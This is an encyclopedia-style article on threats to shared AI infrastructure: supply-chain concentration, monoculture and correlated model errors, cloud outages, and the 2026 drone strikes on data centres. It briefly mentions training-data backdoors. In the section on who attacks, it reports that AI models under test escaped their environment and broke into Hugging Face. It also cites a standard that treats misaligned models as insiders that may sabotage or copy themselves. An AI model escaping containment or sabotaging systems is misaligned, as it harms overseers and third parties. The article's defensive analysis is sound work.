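# Security of shared AI infrastructure against attack and sabotage

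## What shared AI infrastructure is and what counts as an attack on it

Shared AI infrastructure is the set of models, software, cloud services, data centres, power supplies and networks that many separate users of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on at once. A bank, a government department and a student may each choose an AI assistant independently and still use the same model on the same company's machines. A failure in that model or those machines then affects all three at once. Threats include stolen files, corrupted software and physical attacks, such as the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026.

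Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to chart which organisations depend on which others. They searched the public web month by month, starting from 36 large model providers, and extracted business ties among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 documents. Among companies, the best-connected tenth held about 80 percent of the ties. Suppliers of chips and computing power, such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, were furthest upstream, meaning that others build on what they provide. US federal agencies and the US military were near the opposite end, as buyers. The map leaves out private contracts and does not measure how much work flows through each tie, so it is better evidence of who is connected than of how badly a failure would hurt them.

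### The layers behind one request

Suppose an office worker asks Claude Tag a question. Claude Tag is an assistant that works inside the messaging service Slack and runs on models from the AI company Anthropic. Slack is the application layer, which passes the worker's text to the model. Every other company that uses Slack relies on this layer too, whether or not it uses the assistant.

A model consists of weights, which are numbers that anyone with access can copy as a file. Training is the long computation that sets these numbers, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. An attack on a training site delays the next model but may not affect current users, while an attack on inference affects them immediately. One set of weights usually serves many businesses. Cen and colleagues found documents describing how Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, IBM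 rents them when a client needs a larger model, and ByteDance uses them through a licence from Microsoft's Azure cloud. An IBM customer may therefore depend on OpenAI's weights without having dealt with OpenAI.

Serving software loads a model's weights into the memory of specialised chips, feeds in the question and returns the reply. Competing developers build this software on the same few frameworks, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. They often compress the model when deploying it, for example by storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32. Smith and Ingram (2025) point out in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that this conversion gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the model after training, when the developer may believe it is final.

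A cloud service also has a control plane, the software through which the provider allocates, starts, stops and repairs its customers' resources. Cloud providers group their data centres into geographic regions and divide each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power supplies. An AI company can share a region with banks and postal services. In October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the main electricity feed to one of the three zones in Google's London region, according to Haranas's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (2026). A misconfigured controller delayed the return of power, and services were disrupted for about six hours. The businesses affected included HSBC, Lloyds Bank and Royal Mail.

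The chips come from a much smaller circle of suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the layers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is supplier i's share, as a fraction. A monopolist scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same score. Use of the most capable models scores about 1,150, or roughly nine equal firms, and cloud services score 1,410, or about seven. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip, scores 4,174, or between two and three firms. Advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90 percent of it. The figure for models is the least reliable because it comes from a single service, OpenRouter, which routes requests among models.

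Some of these dependencies would disrupt AI services sooner than others if they failed. If TSMC stopped production tomorrow, chips already installed in data centers would keep running, and the shortage would affect repairs and expansion later. A control plane failure can interrupt service the same day.

The building that houses the racks must supply them with electricity and remove their heat. A rack of AI chips draws between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and above 100 kilowatts it needs liquid cooling, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, which summarises a study by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories. Older data centres must be rebuilt to run such equipment, so an operator that loses a modern site cannot move into just any empty one. Project Rainier, a site in Indiana that serves Anthropic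 and Amazon, draws an estimated 751 megawatts. The grid that powers such a site also supplies homes, hospitals and factories.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes how closely the physical parts constrain one another. More computing at a site requires more power, which requires more cooling and water, and the extra water use may breach a permit and rule the site out for further work. The worker's reply then travels back over city, regional and long-distance optical cables, usually alongside a lot of non-AI traffic.

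### Availability, integrity and confidentiality

Security specialists group what an attacker can take away from such a system under three headings. The first is availability, which is whether the system works when its users need it. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all had outages at the same time, and complaints about ChatGPT on the tracking site Downdetector passed 74,000, as RTTNews reported in *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026). Microsoft's Azure cloud also had problems that morning, which led to speculation about a common cause, but the timing alone does not establish one.

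Integrity is whether the system does what it was built to do. Smith and Ingram describe a 2017 experiment in which Gu and colleagues put doctored pictures into the training data of a program that recognises road signs. The program read ordinary stop signs correctly but read a stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. Hidden behaviour like this, which appears only when a chosen trigger is present, is called a backdoor. It is harder to notice than an outage because the system keeps running and is nearly always right.

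Confidentiality is whether the system's secrets stay secret. The weights are the most valuable secret, but personal data can also leak. Fredrikson and colleagues showed in 2015 that an attacker could reconstruct recognisable faces from a facial recognition model. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories against the strongest states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for all three properties and for protecting more than the weights. Their list of assets includes a model's inputs, which someone could use to poison it, and its outputs, which someone could use to train an imitation.

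### Sabotage, accident, theft, espionage and misuse

An accident and an attack can do identical damage. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) notes that a silent memory error can corrupt a model's weights and make it misclassify systematically. An intruder who edits the same weights can cause the same failure. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent, placing unintended harm under safety and deliberate attack under security.

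Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number computed from the text. If noise on the line garbles the message, Bob's own calculation no longer matches the checksum, and he knows something went wrong. But if Eve alters the message on purpose, she can compute a new checksum for her version, and Bob's check succeeds. To catch her, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key Eve does not have. In larger systems too, a safeguard that works well against random faults may be useless against someone who knows it is there.

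Sabotage is deliberate damage or corruption, open or hidden, meant to make a system fail or misbehave. It can leave the system running. Smith and Ingram list slower responses, floods of false alarms and reduced accuracy among the results an attacker may want. Theft is taking something valuable, such as model weights or customer data. Espionage is secretly collecting information, and a spy generally prefers that the system keep running because a failure invites an investigation.

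Misuse of a working model is the hardest case to separate from sabotage of shared infrastructure. The practical test is whether the act changes what other users receive. A person who talks a chatbot past its safety filters to get malicious code has deliberately made it misbehave, and Lin and colleagues count this as a security failure. It is misuse rather than sabotage, because everyone else's chatbot behaves as before. If the same person hides instructions in a web page so that other people's assistants read them and give false answers, that is sabotage.

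### Three test cases

When someone steals a copy of a model's weights, the original stays where it was and users notice nothing. Confidentiality has failed, but availability and integrity have not. This is theft, and also espionage if a rival wanted to learn how the model works. Thiergart and colleagues distinguish theft from sabotage even in their building rules, where the requirements depend on whether a laboratory fears only the theft of weights and keys or sabotage as well.

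Stealing a model's weights can still help an attacker sabotage it later. Someone who has the weights can calculate a small change to an input that will cause a chosen error, whereas an outsider has to find that change by repeatedly querying the model. Smith and Ingram doubt that such calculations are the main danger, because an attacker who has already broken into the surrounding computers often has easier ways to do harm.

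A provider that cuts off a customer does so deliberately, and the customer loses availability. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor, a programming tool, on 12 November, after Elon Musk's company SpaceX had bought Cursor's parent firm. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that one of its reasons was Musk's admission in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Truell also said OpenAI accounted for about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic. Users could still reach the models with their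 own accounts or through other clouds.

This is a refusal to supply. OpenAI gave notice under a contract, and its models kept working as designed for everyone else. It would have been sabotage if OpenAI had secretly sent Cursor's users worse answers while the contract was in force.

Refusing to supply an input can still do more damage than many attacks, and Akimitsu's analysis explains when. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in its price raises that cost by about θ percent. For gallium, a metal used in chips, θ is close to zero, so even a steep price rise hardly matters to the chipmaker, but the chip can't be made without it. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Export bans of this kind belong in any account of dependence on shared systems, but they are economic coercion rather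 than attacks because they don't break or corrupt anything.

A botched update is the case most easily confused with sabotage. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365, a package of email and office services, suffered an outage that lasted almost 24 hours. *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, an IBTimes UK article, traces the cause to a fix with a hidden defect that engineers installed in July. The defect had no effect for more than three months, until Microsoft's Teams service shifted its traffic onto the gateway servers that also handled email, while nearly 14 percent of those servers were out of service for another reason. The extra load triggered the defect. Requests moved from failed servers to healthy ones and overloaded those too, and in under two hours more than 80 percent of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. The tools that let ChatGPT and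 Claude read Microsoft 365 email also returned errors, although the models were not at fault.

Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no sign of malicious activity and that messages waited in a queue until the system could deliver them. The outage was therefore an accident that affected availability. A saboteur would try to plant the same kind of flaw, one that lies dormant until particular conditions trigger it, and in the first hours sabotage and accident can look the same. Only an investigation of how the flaw got there can tell them apart. An accident is the better first guess, since Haranas attributes the major cloud outages of 2026 mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, with the drone strikes in the Gulf a conspicuous exception.

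### Who attacks and why

Criminals mostly want money, which they can get by selling stolen data or demanding payment to restore a service. Haranas cites an estimate from the software company New Relic that a serious outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average. A victim losing money at that rate has a reason to pay. Activists want publicity, or want a project stopped. Most opposition to data centres, often over their use of power and water, is lawful protest, and it becomes an attack only when someone damages or disables a system. A hostile state could also amplify such opposition, according to the study summarised by Help Net Security.

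Insiders are employees or contractors who misuse access they already have. They may be selling secrets, acting on a grievance or working for a foreign government. They matter because they start inside defences that an outsider would need months to penetrate.

States have the most resources and the widest choice of methods. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They expect a state either to want the most capable models for itself, which leads to theft, or to want to keep a rival from having them, which leads to sabotage. Some targets may have no public customers, since the draft standard anticipates laboratories whose models are worth more for automating research than for serving the public. A state can also use force, which is why *AI Sovereignty* (2026), the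 Maryland and Sandia study, treats data centres as strategic targets. Cyber operations, though, leave less evidence of who was responsible.

Autonomous AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, joined this list in earnest in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped their closed environment, found a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models. Cen and colleagues collected 35 documents on the incident from 18 publishers. The incident is hard to classify if an attack requires human intent. Lin and colleagues place harm from a model with misaligned objectives under safety, alongside accidents. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems, and say that defences against it largely overlap with those against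 states. Their classification is more useful to the owner of the systems under attack. Hugging Face had to deal with an intruder that searched for weaknesses and exploited them, and a defence designed only for random faults would have been of little use.

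## Why wide use and effectiveness make a system a target

Criminals, spies and hostile states want different things from an attack, but most of them can get more of it from a system that many people rely on. The argument that success makes a system a target has four premises:

1. A system that works well gains users.
2. Those users let their alternatives lapse.
3. One successful attack on the system then harms all of them at once.
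4. Attackers will therefore spend more on attacking it than they would on attacking any single user.

Users usually become dependent on a system without deciding to. A firm that hands its customer enquiries to an AI model stops hiring people to answer them, and after a few years it may have nobody who can. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) described a stronger kind of lock-in, in which firms that wanted to leave Microsoft Office stayed because they had to exchange documents with others who used it. Some firms do keep alternatives. Cursor's chief executive said the company sent so little of its traffic to OpenAI that it could lose OpenAI's models and keep most of its service.

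### A hundred organisations and one provider

Suppose a hundred organisations each run their own system, and each system has an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. On average, one organisation a year loses its service. If all hundred move to a shared provider with a 0.2 percent yearly chance of failure, the average falls to 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 organisations a year. An organisation that cares only about its own service should move.

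But the losses now arrive all at once. With separate systems, ten or more organisations would fail in the same year about once in 13 million years. With the shared provider, all hundred fail together about once in 500 years. Whether this is worse depends on how the harm adds up. If one hospital loses its records system, ambulances can take patients to the next hospital, but not if every hospital has lost its records. If harm is proportional to the number of organisations that are down, the shared provider leads to one-fifth as much harm on average. If harm grows with the square of that number, it leads to about ten times as much.

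Both results assume a fixed probability of failure, which is reasonable for burst pipes and software bugs. An attacker chooses where to strike. Let v be what the attacker gains from each organisation put out of service, n the number of organisations that one attack reaches, q its chance of success and c its cost. The attack pays when

q × n × v > c

If v is $100,000 and c is $1 million, an attack on a single organisation would lose money even if it were certain to succeed. An attack on the shared provider could gain $10 million, so it would be profitable on average at any chance of success above 10 percent. The provider's yearly risk of 0.2 percent came from years when nobody was trying to attack it, so it no longer applies. If attackers raise that risk to 1 percent, the hundred organisations lose as much on average as they did with separate systems. At 5 percent, they lose five times as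 much.

The evidence that attackers reason this way is weaker than the arithmetic. *AI Sovereignty* proposes that once AI adds to a country's power, rivals gain a reason to degrade its chips, electricity, water and data, but this is a hypothesis from a qualitative model, with no figures for what attackers spend. Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres provide a real case. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used those sites for military work. It suggests that Iran wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, hurt American technology companies that support the US stock market, and interrupt payments and banking. Those gains depend on the sites being prominent and widely used. Iran also struck other targets in the Gulf, so wide use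 was at most one reason among several.

### Many copies of one program

The example also assumes that an attacker must repeat the work for each organisation. If all hundred run the same software with the same flaw, one attack can reach them all. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components that were supposed to fail independently.

Geer and six other specialists made this argument about Microsoft Windows, which accounted for 94 percent of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. They borrowed the term "monoculture" from farming, where a single blight can destroy a field planted with one crop. Their main examples were Nimda and Slammer, two worms, or programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. The worms spread fast because each new machine was usually much like the last. Slammer used a flaw that Microsoft had issued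 a fix for six months earlier, but many users had not installed it.

Spare machines are a good defence against random faults but do little against a worm, because they have the same flaw as the machines they replace. Geer and colleagues therefore recommended diversity, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50 percent of the machines in a critical industry or a government. A trade association that had opposed Microsoft during its antitrust case published the report, and wrote in the introduction that it and the report's seven writers had reached their conclusions independently of each other. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security company @Stake after the report appeared, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

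Only part of the argument carries over to AI. Geer and colleagues distinguished attacks that cascade through many similar machines from attacks on a unique and indispensable target, such as the computer that handles emergency calls. A model that its developer runs centrally is closer to the second kind of target. An attack on it doesn't need to spread from user to user, and the developer can repair it for everyone at once. Downloadable weights and the software that serves them are more like Windows. Thousands of operators run their own copies and install fixes at their own pace or never, and one compromised library can reach many of them.

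### When everyone takes the same advice

A shared system can leave its users worse off even if nobody attacks it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simple hiring market. Two firms each want one employee, and each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. The human evaluators make independent mistakes. The algorithm makes fewer, but if both firms use it, they get the same list with the same mistakes.

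For any level of human accuracy, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever the other does, and yet the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had relied on people. The theorem needs two conditions. One is that a second opinion has value. Let π and σ be two independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the true worth of the candidates that π places first and second. The condition is

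E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

One condition is that when two rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's favourite is better on average than its runner-up. A firm that chooses second from a shared list always gets the runner-up, but if it uses its own ranking it sometimes gets a different favourite. A slightly more accurate shared list may not make up for losing that chance. The other condition is that the firm choosing second does better when its competitor ranks less accurately, because a good candidate is then more likely to be left. Part of what a firm gains from the algorithm therefore comes at its competitor's expense.

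How much harm this does in practice is disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It does not settle the question for other models of monoculture. Neither analysis includes an attacker. Someone who tampered with the shared list would mislead both firms at once, and a limit calculated for honest errors would not apply. The theorem's more important result for security is that both firms adopt the algorithm anyway. Warning each user separately about concentration won't change a choice that is in that user's own interest.

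### Rival models, shared mistakes

Buying models from different companies helps only to the extent that the models fail differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the Hugging Face data and 60 percent of the time on Helm. If wrong answers were random, the rates would be 13 percent and 33 percent.

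Models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

They then had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions and used the ratings to simulate a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, an applicant would have a 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent, chance of getting no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got none. Some overlap in rejections is legitimate, since a weak application should do badly at many firms,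 but the result shows that 20 models may provide little variety.

Comparing errors with random guessing can overstate how alike two models are, because unrelated models might both choose the same tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this in a test of 38 models, or 703 pairs, on ten sets of questions. For each pair, it estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the mistakes of the other 36 models. It then scored shared failure on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. It also estimated how alike two models were by compressing samples of their writing together, since texts with shared patterns compress into a smaller file. Pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 for shared failure, and pairs with the least similar writing scored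 0.086. Choosing models whose writing differs may therefore roughly halve the excess shared failure, though this is a correlation and some excess remains. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had almost no relation to shared failure, so two assistants can give quite different replies and still share their mistakes.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for what correlation does to a group. If N models each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average error is

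(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people.

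Voting among models has the same limit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) compared the majority vote of 15 models with the best single model. The vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions and the best model on 90.5 percent, even though for 98.4 percent of them at least one model had the right answer. Mixing models still has some value. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Ron and colleagues in which combining models made failures less correlated, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent.

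Ross and colleagues also tested what happens when someone feeds many models the same falsehood. First they gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured how similarly the models behaved, after removing each model's response to an asset's true value. More capable models behaved more alike, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found this trend in models' mistakes. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but with only 21 pairs of models, the test could easily have missed the modest effect that Kim and colleagues found in much larger samples.

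Ross and colleagues next simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside random traders. With accurate information, more AI traders brought the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then showed every AI trader eight comments a round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were AI, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. Every order had moved the price in the right direction under neutral commentary, but only 42 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders did so under the false commentary. An attacker could get this result by corrupting a source that all the models read, without touching the models themselves.

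Ordinary mistakes on an exam are only indirect evidence about attacks. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) studied attacks directly in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They found that fewer distinct attacks are enough to defeat a group of models when the models were trained on the outputs of a common teacher. A customer who keeps a second company's model in reserve is therefore better protected against an outage at the first company than against an attack that works on both models.

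### One empty address record

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 shows how widely one fault can spread, even without an attacker. It started in DynamoDB, a database service in the company's Northern Virginia region. Other programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a service's name into the network addresses of its machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program regularly created new lists of addresses and three others installed them. AWS ran these three in separate availability zones so that if one failed, the other two could continue.

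The failure occurred because two of the three redundant installers interfered with each other. One was running unusually late, and its check that its list was current was out of date by the time it wrote the list, so it overwrote a newer list that the second installer had just put in place. The second installer then cleaned up old lists and deleted this one as obsolete, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. The automation could not repair the empty record, and engineers had to fix it by hand.

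AWS restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. The system that manages AWS's physical servers keeps a lease on each one and needs DynamoDB to renew it. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases expired. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed new leases at once that the requests timed out and joined the queue again, and customers could not start new virtual servers. Later, a backlog of network updates made healthy machines fail their health checks, so AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, took them out of service.

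InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage affected most services in Amazon's most popular region. According to heise online's *AWS Outage*, the messaging app Signal and Amazon's own video and music services were down for hours. Some effects reached beyond Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers of the data warehouse Redshift in every AWS region could not run queries with one common type of login, because Redshift checked those logins in Virginia. For almost three hours, customers across AWS also could not file support requests.

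The damage was limited because virtual servers that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those copies. The outage shows how much an attacker would gain by causing the same failure. It is little evidence of how likely such an attack is, since the attacker would need access deep inside AWS or knowledge of a flaw that its engineers had missed. A saboteur with continued access would also have interfered with the repairs, which nobody did during this outage.

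### When a large provider is safer

The usual reply is that a large provider can afford defences that its customers cannot. If each of the hundred organisations in the example spends $50,000 a year on security, few of them can hire one good specialist, but together they can give a shared provider $5 million a year. If that money raises the cost of a successful attack from $1 million to $12 million, the attack no longer pays, because the attacker can gain at most $10 million. This argument holds as long as the provider's defences raise the attacker's costs faster than new customers raise the attacker's gains.

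Geer and colleagues accepted this for unique targets, which a society can identify and surround with trained people. Their complaint was about the millions of ordinary users whom nobody could protect that way. In *Re: CyberInsecurity*, a post on a security mailing list, Weimer (2003) disputed even that complaint. He wanted companies to spend properly on defending a uniform set of computers, and pointed out that many had done nothing against the recent worms. His advice suits a cloud provider better than it suited the office computers of 2003, because the provider has full-time staff and one set of systems to maintain.

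A single supplier can create some of the missing diversity itself. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to resist viruses and worms. Because the copies differ, an attack that works on one machine is less likely to work on the next, but all the copies come from one company and may share a design flaw.

Size also helps a provider withstand physical attack if its data centres are spread out. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* contrasts Ukraine, which runs much of its digital infrastructure on AWS and can move services abroad when Russia hits a data centre, with Russia, which relies heavily on a few large sites run by the Russian company Yandex. AWS likewise advised its Gulf customers to move to other regions after the Iranian strikes. Moving to another region protects customers against the loss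 of a building, but not against a flaw in the control plane or a backdoor in a model's weights, because the provider's other regions use the same software.

### Attackers who depend on the target

An attacker may hesitate to break a system that it uses itself. If a successful attack would cost the attacker d in lost services, the condition becomes

q × (n × v − d) > c

A state whose banks, ministries and exporters run on a foreign cloud has a large d, and so might a criminal group that rents its servers there. For such attackers, wide use increases both the harm they can do to others and the chance that they would harm themselves. This risk seems to have done little to restrain Iran. The harms that RUSI lists fell on the Gulf states, American companies and people who could not pay or bank as usual.

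Attackers' own reliance on a shared system is a weaker deterrent against targeted attacks. A strike on one region does not affect an attacker whose services run in another. A backdoor that activates only when a chosen victim's name appears leaves the model working for everyone else, including the attacker. Stealing a model's weights does not interrupt the service, so relying on it gives an attacker no reason for restraint.

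The incentive to leave shared systems alone also weakens when countries withdraw from them. Russia has banned foreign services such as WhatsApp and pushed its people towards a government-run app, so it has less to lose if the foreign services fail. A country that builds its own AI infrastructure may protect itself from being cut off by others, but it also loses a reason not to attack theirs.

Finally, an attacker has to know that it depends on the target. RUSI notes that most governments cannot say which of their critical services run on which large cloud, or where the machines are. A government in that position could order an attack on a rival's provider without knowing that its own hospitals use the same provider.

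## Military strikes on data centres in 2026

At least four states attacked data centres from the air between March and December 2026: Iran, Russia, Ukraine, and either the United States or Israel. Most public information about the damage comes from the attacker, who gains by exaggerating it, or from the site's owner, who gains by playing it down. An owner's admission of a loss is therefore strong evidence, while an attacker's claim to have destroyed a site is weak unless the owner, a witness or satellite imagery supports it.

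### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Tehran and other Iranian cities on 28 February and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (China Daily, 2026). Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel and against US assets in the region. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

Amazon's status page, as quoted by 404 Media, put the first hit at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which was 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* (2026) also puts the company's first notice in the late afternoon. An analysis from Georgia Tech (2026) says the drones struck before dawn, perhaps because its source mistook Pacific time for local time.

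The two sites were in different availability zones, so Iran had hit two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region. In Bahrain, a drone came down near another Amazon site and damaged it, and one zone there had a long power cut. The strikes disrupted roughly 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region.

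Amazon at first described a local power problem, and on the Sunday evening it expected restoring connectivity to take several hours. A day later it acknowledged the drone strikes and warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). For some of the data, the outcome was worse than that warning suggested.

RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, since its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and its drones could easily hit a building of that size. Georgia Tech's analysis suggests that Iran may have chosen the sites because they were large, fragile and without air defences of their own. It notes that Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and that only a few of those that got through to civilian targets reached data centres.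 Both views can be right, because an attacker can deliberately pick an easy target.

Amazon described the Bahrain attack as a near miss, but Iran's Fars News Agency said it was deliberate and was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Whether the strikes interrupted any US military computing is unknown. Sean Gorman, a US Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States, but that the Gulf sites could have held contractors' data.

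### How fire, power cuts and water spread the damage

Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Each of these can disable equipment that the drone did not hit.

The first hit in the UAE threw off sparks and started a fire. Firefighters cannot safely spray water around live electrical equipment, so the fire department shut off both the mains supply and the generators while it worked. The generators were there to keep the data centre running if the grid failed, but they stood on the same site, so servers that the fire had not touched lost main and backup power together. Amazon needed permission to turn the power back on before it could restart them.

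Water caused further damage. A server that survives an explosion a few rooms away may still fail if water reaches its circuits. Even a dry server with power must stay off if the cooling plant is broken, because it would overheat. A drone carrying a small amount of explosives can therefore shut down a large data centre.

Amazon separates its availability zones to contain this kind of disruption, but that helped less in March because the same attacker hit two zones in one region.

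### Bank Sepah and Iran's lists of targets

On 11 March a missile struck a data centre in Tehran that belonged to the state-run Bank Sepah. According to Georgia Tech's analysis, the United States or Israel apparently fired it, whereas Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, attributes an attack on an Iranian data centre to the United States. Asia Society describes the target as the bank's digital security centre and says it was struck because of the bank's alleged ties to the Iranian military.

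There may have been other strikes in Tehran. UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that the United States and Israel attacked "data centers", in the plural, linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of its armed forces. It is unclear how many sites they hit and which services Iranians lost. The Gulf strikes are much better documented because Amazon had to explain the failures to its customers.

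After the first Gulf strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of what the Guards considered "legitimate targets" for future attacks. Goldman describes a list of 29 technology sites in the region, including some owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir.

On 31 March the Guards threatened companies rather than particular buildings. They named 18 firms that they accused of helping to plan and monitor targets for US strikes, according to Capacity. The firms included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Intel, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. The last three are also partners, with OpenAI, in Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI site outside the United States.

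### Bahrain from April to July

The next strike came a day later, on 1 April, when Iran hit an Amazon site in Bahrain, according to a Financial Times report cited in Georgia Tech's analysis. Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reported that the Guards claimed the attack and called it retaliation for assassinations. They said the site was one of seven US and Israeli-linked targets.

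Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. But Bahrain's Interior Ministry had reported a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility*. Amazon later confirmed that it lost a second Bahrain zone in April, which took the whole region offline. The timing suggests that the 1 April strike was the cause. Goldman dates the initial attack in Bahrain to 30 April, but Amazon reported damage there in early March.

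On 2 April the Guards also said they had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Dubai's government media office called the report false. That denial doesn't settle the matter, since a government has reasons to deny a successful attack on its territory. But the strike remains unconfirmed, because Oracle has not acknowledged it and no outage has been reported.

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June meant to lead to peace, but the fighting resumed. On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Nobody could verify the claim at the time, according to *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026).

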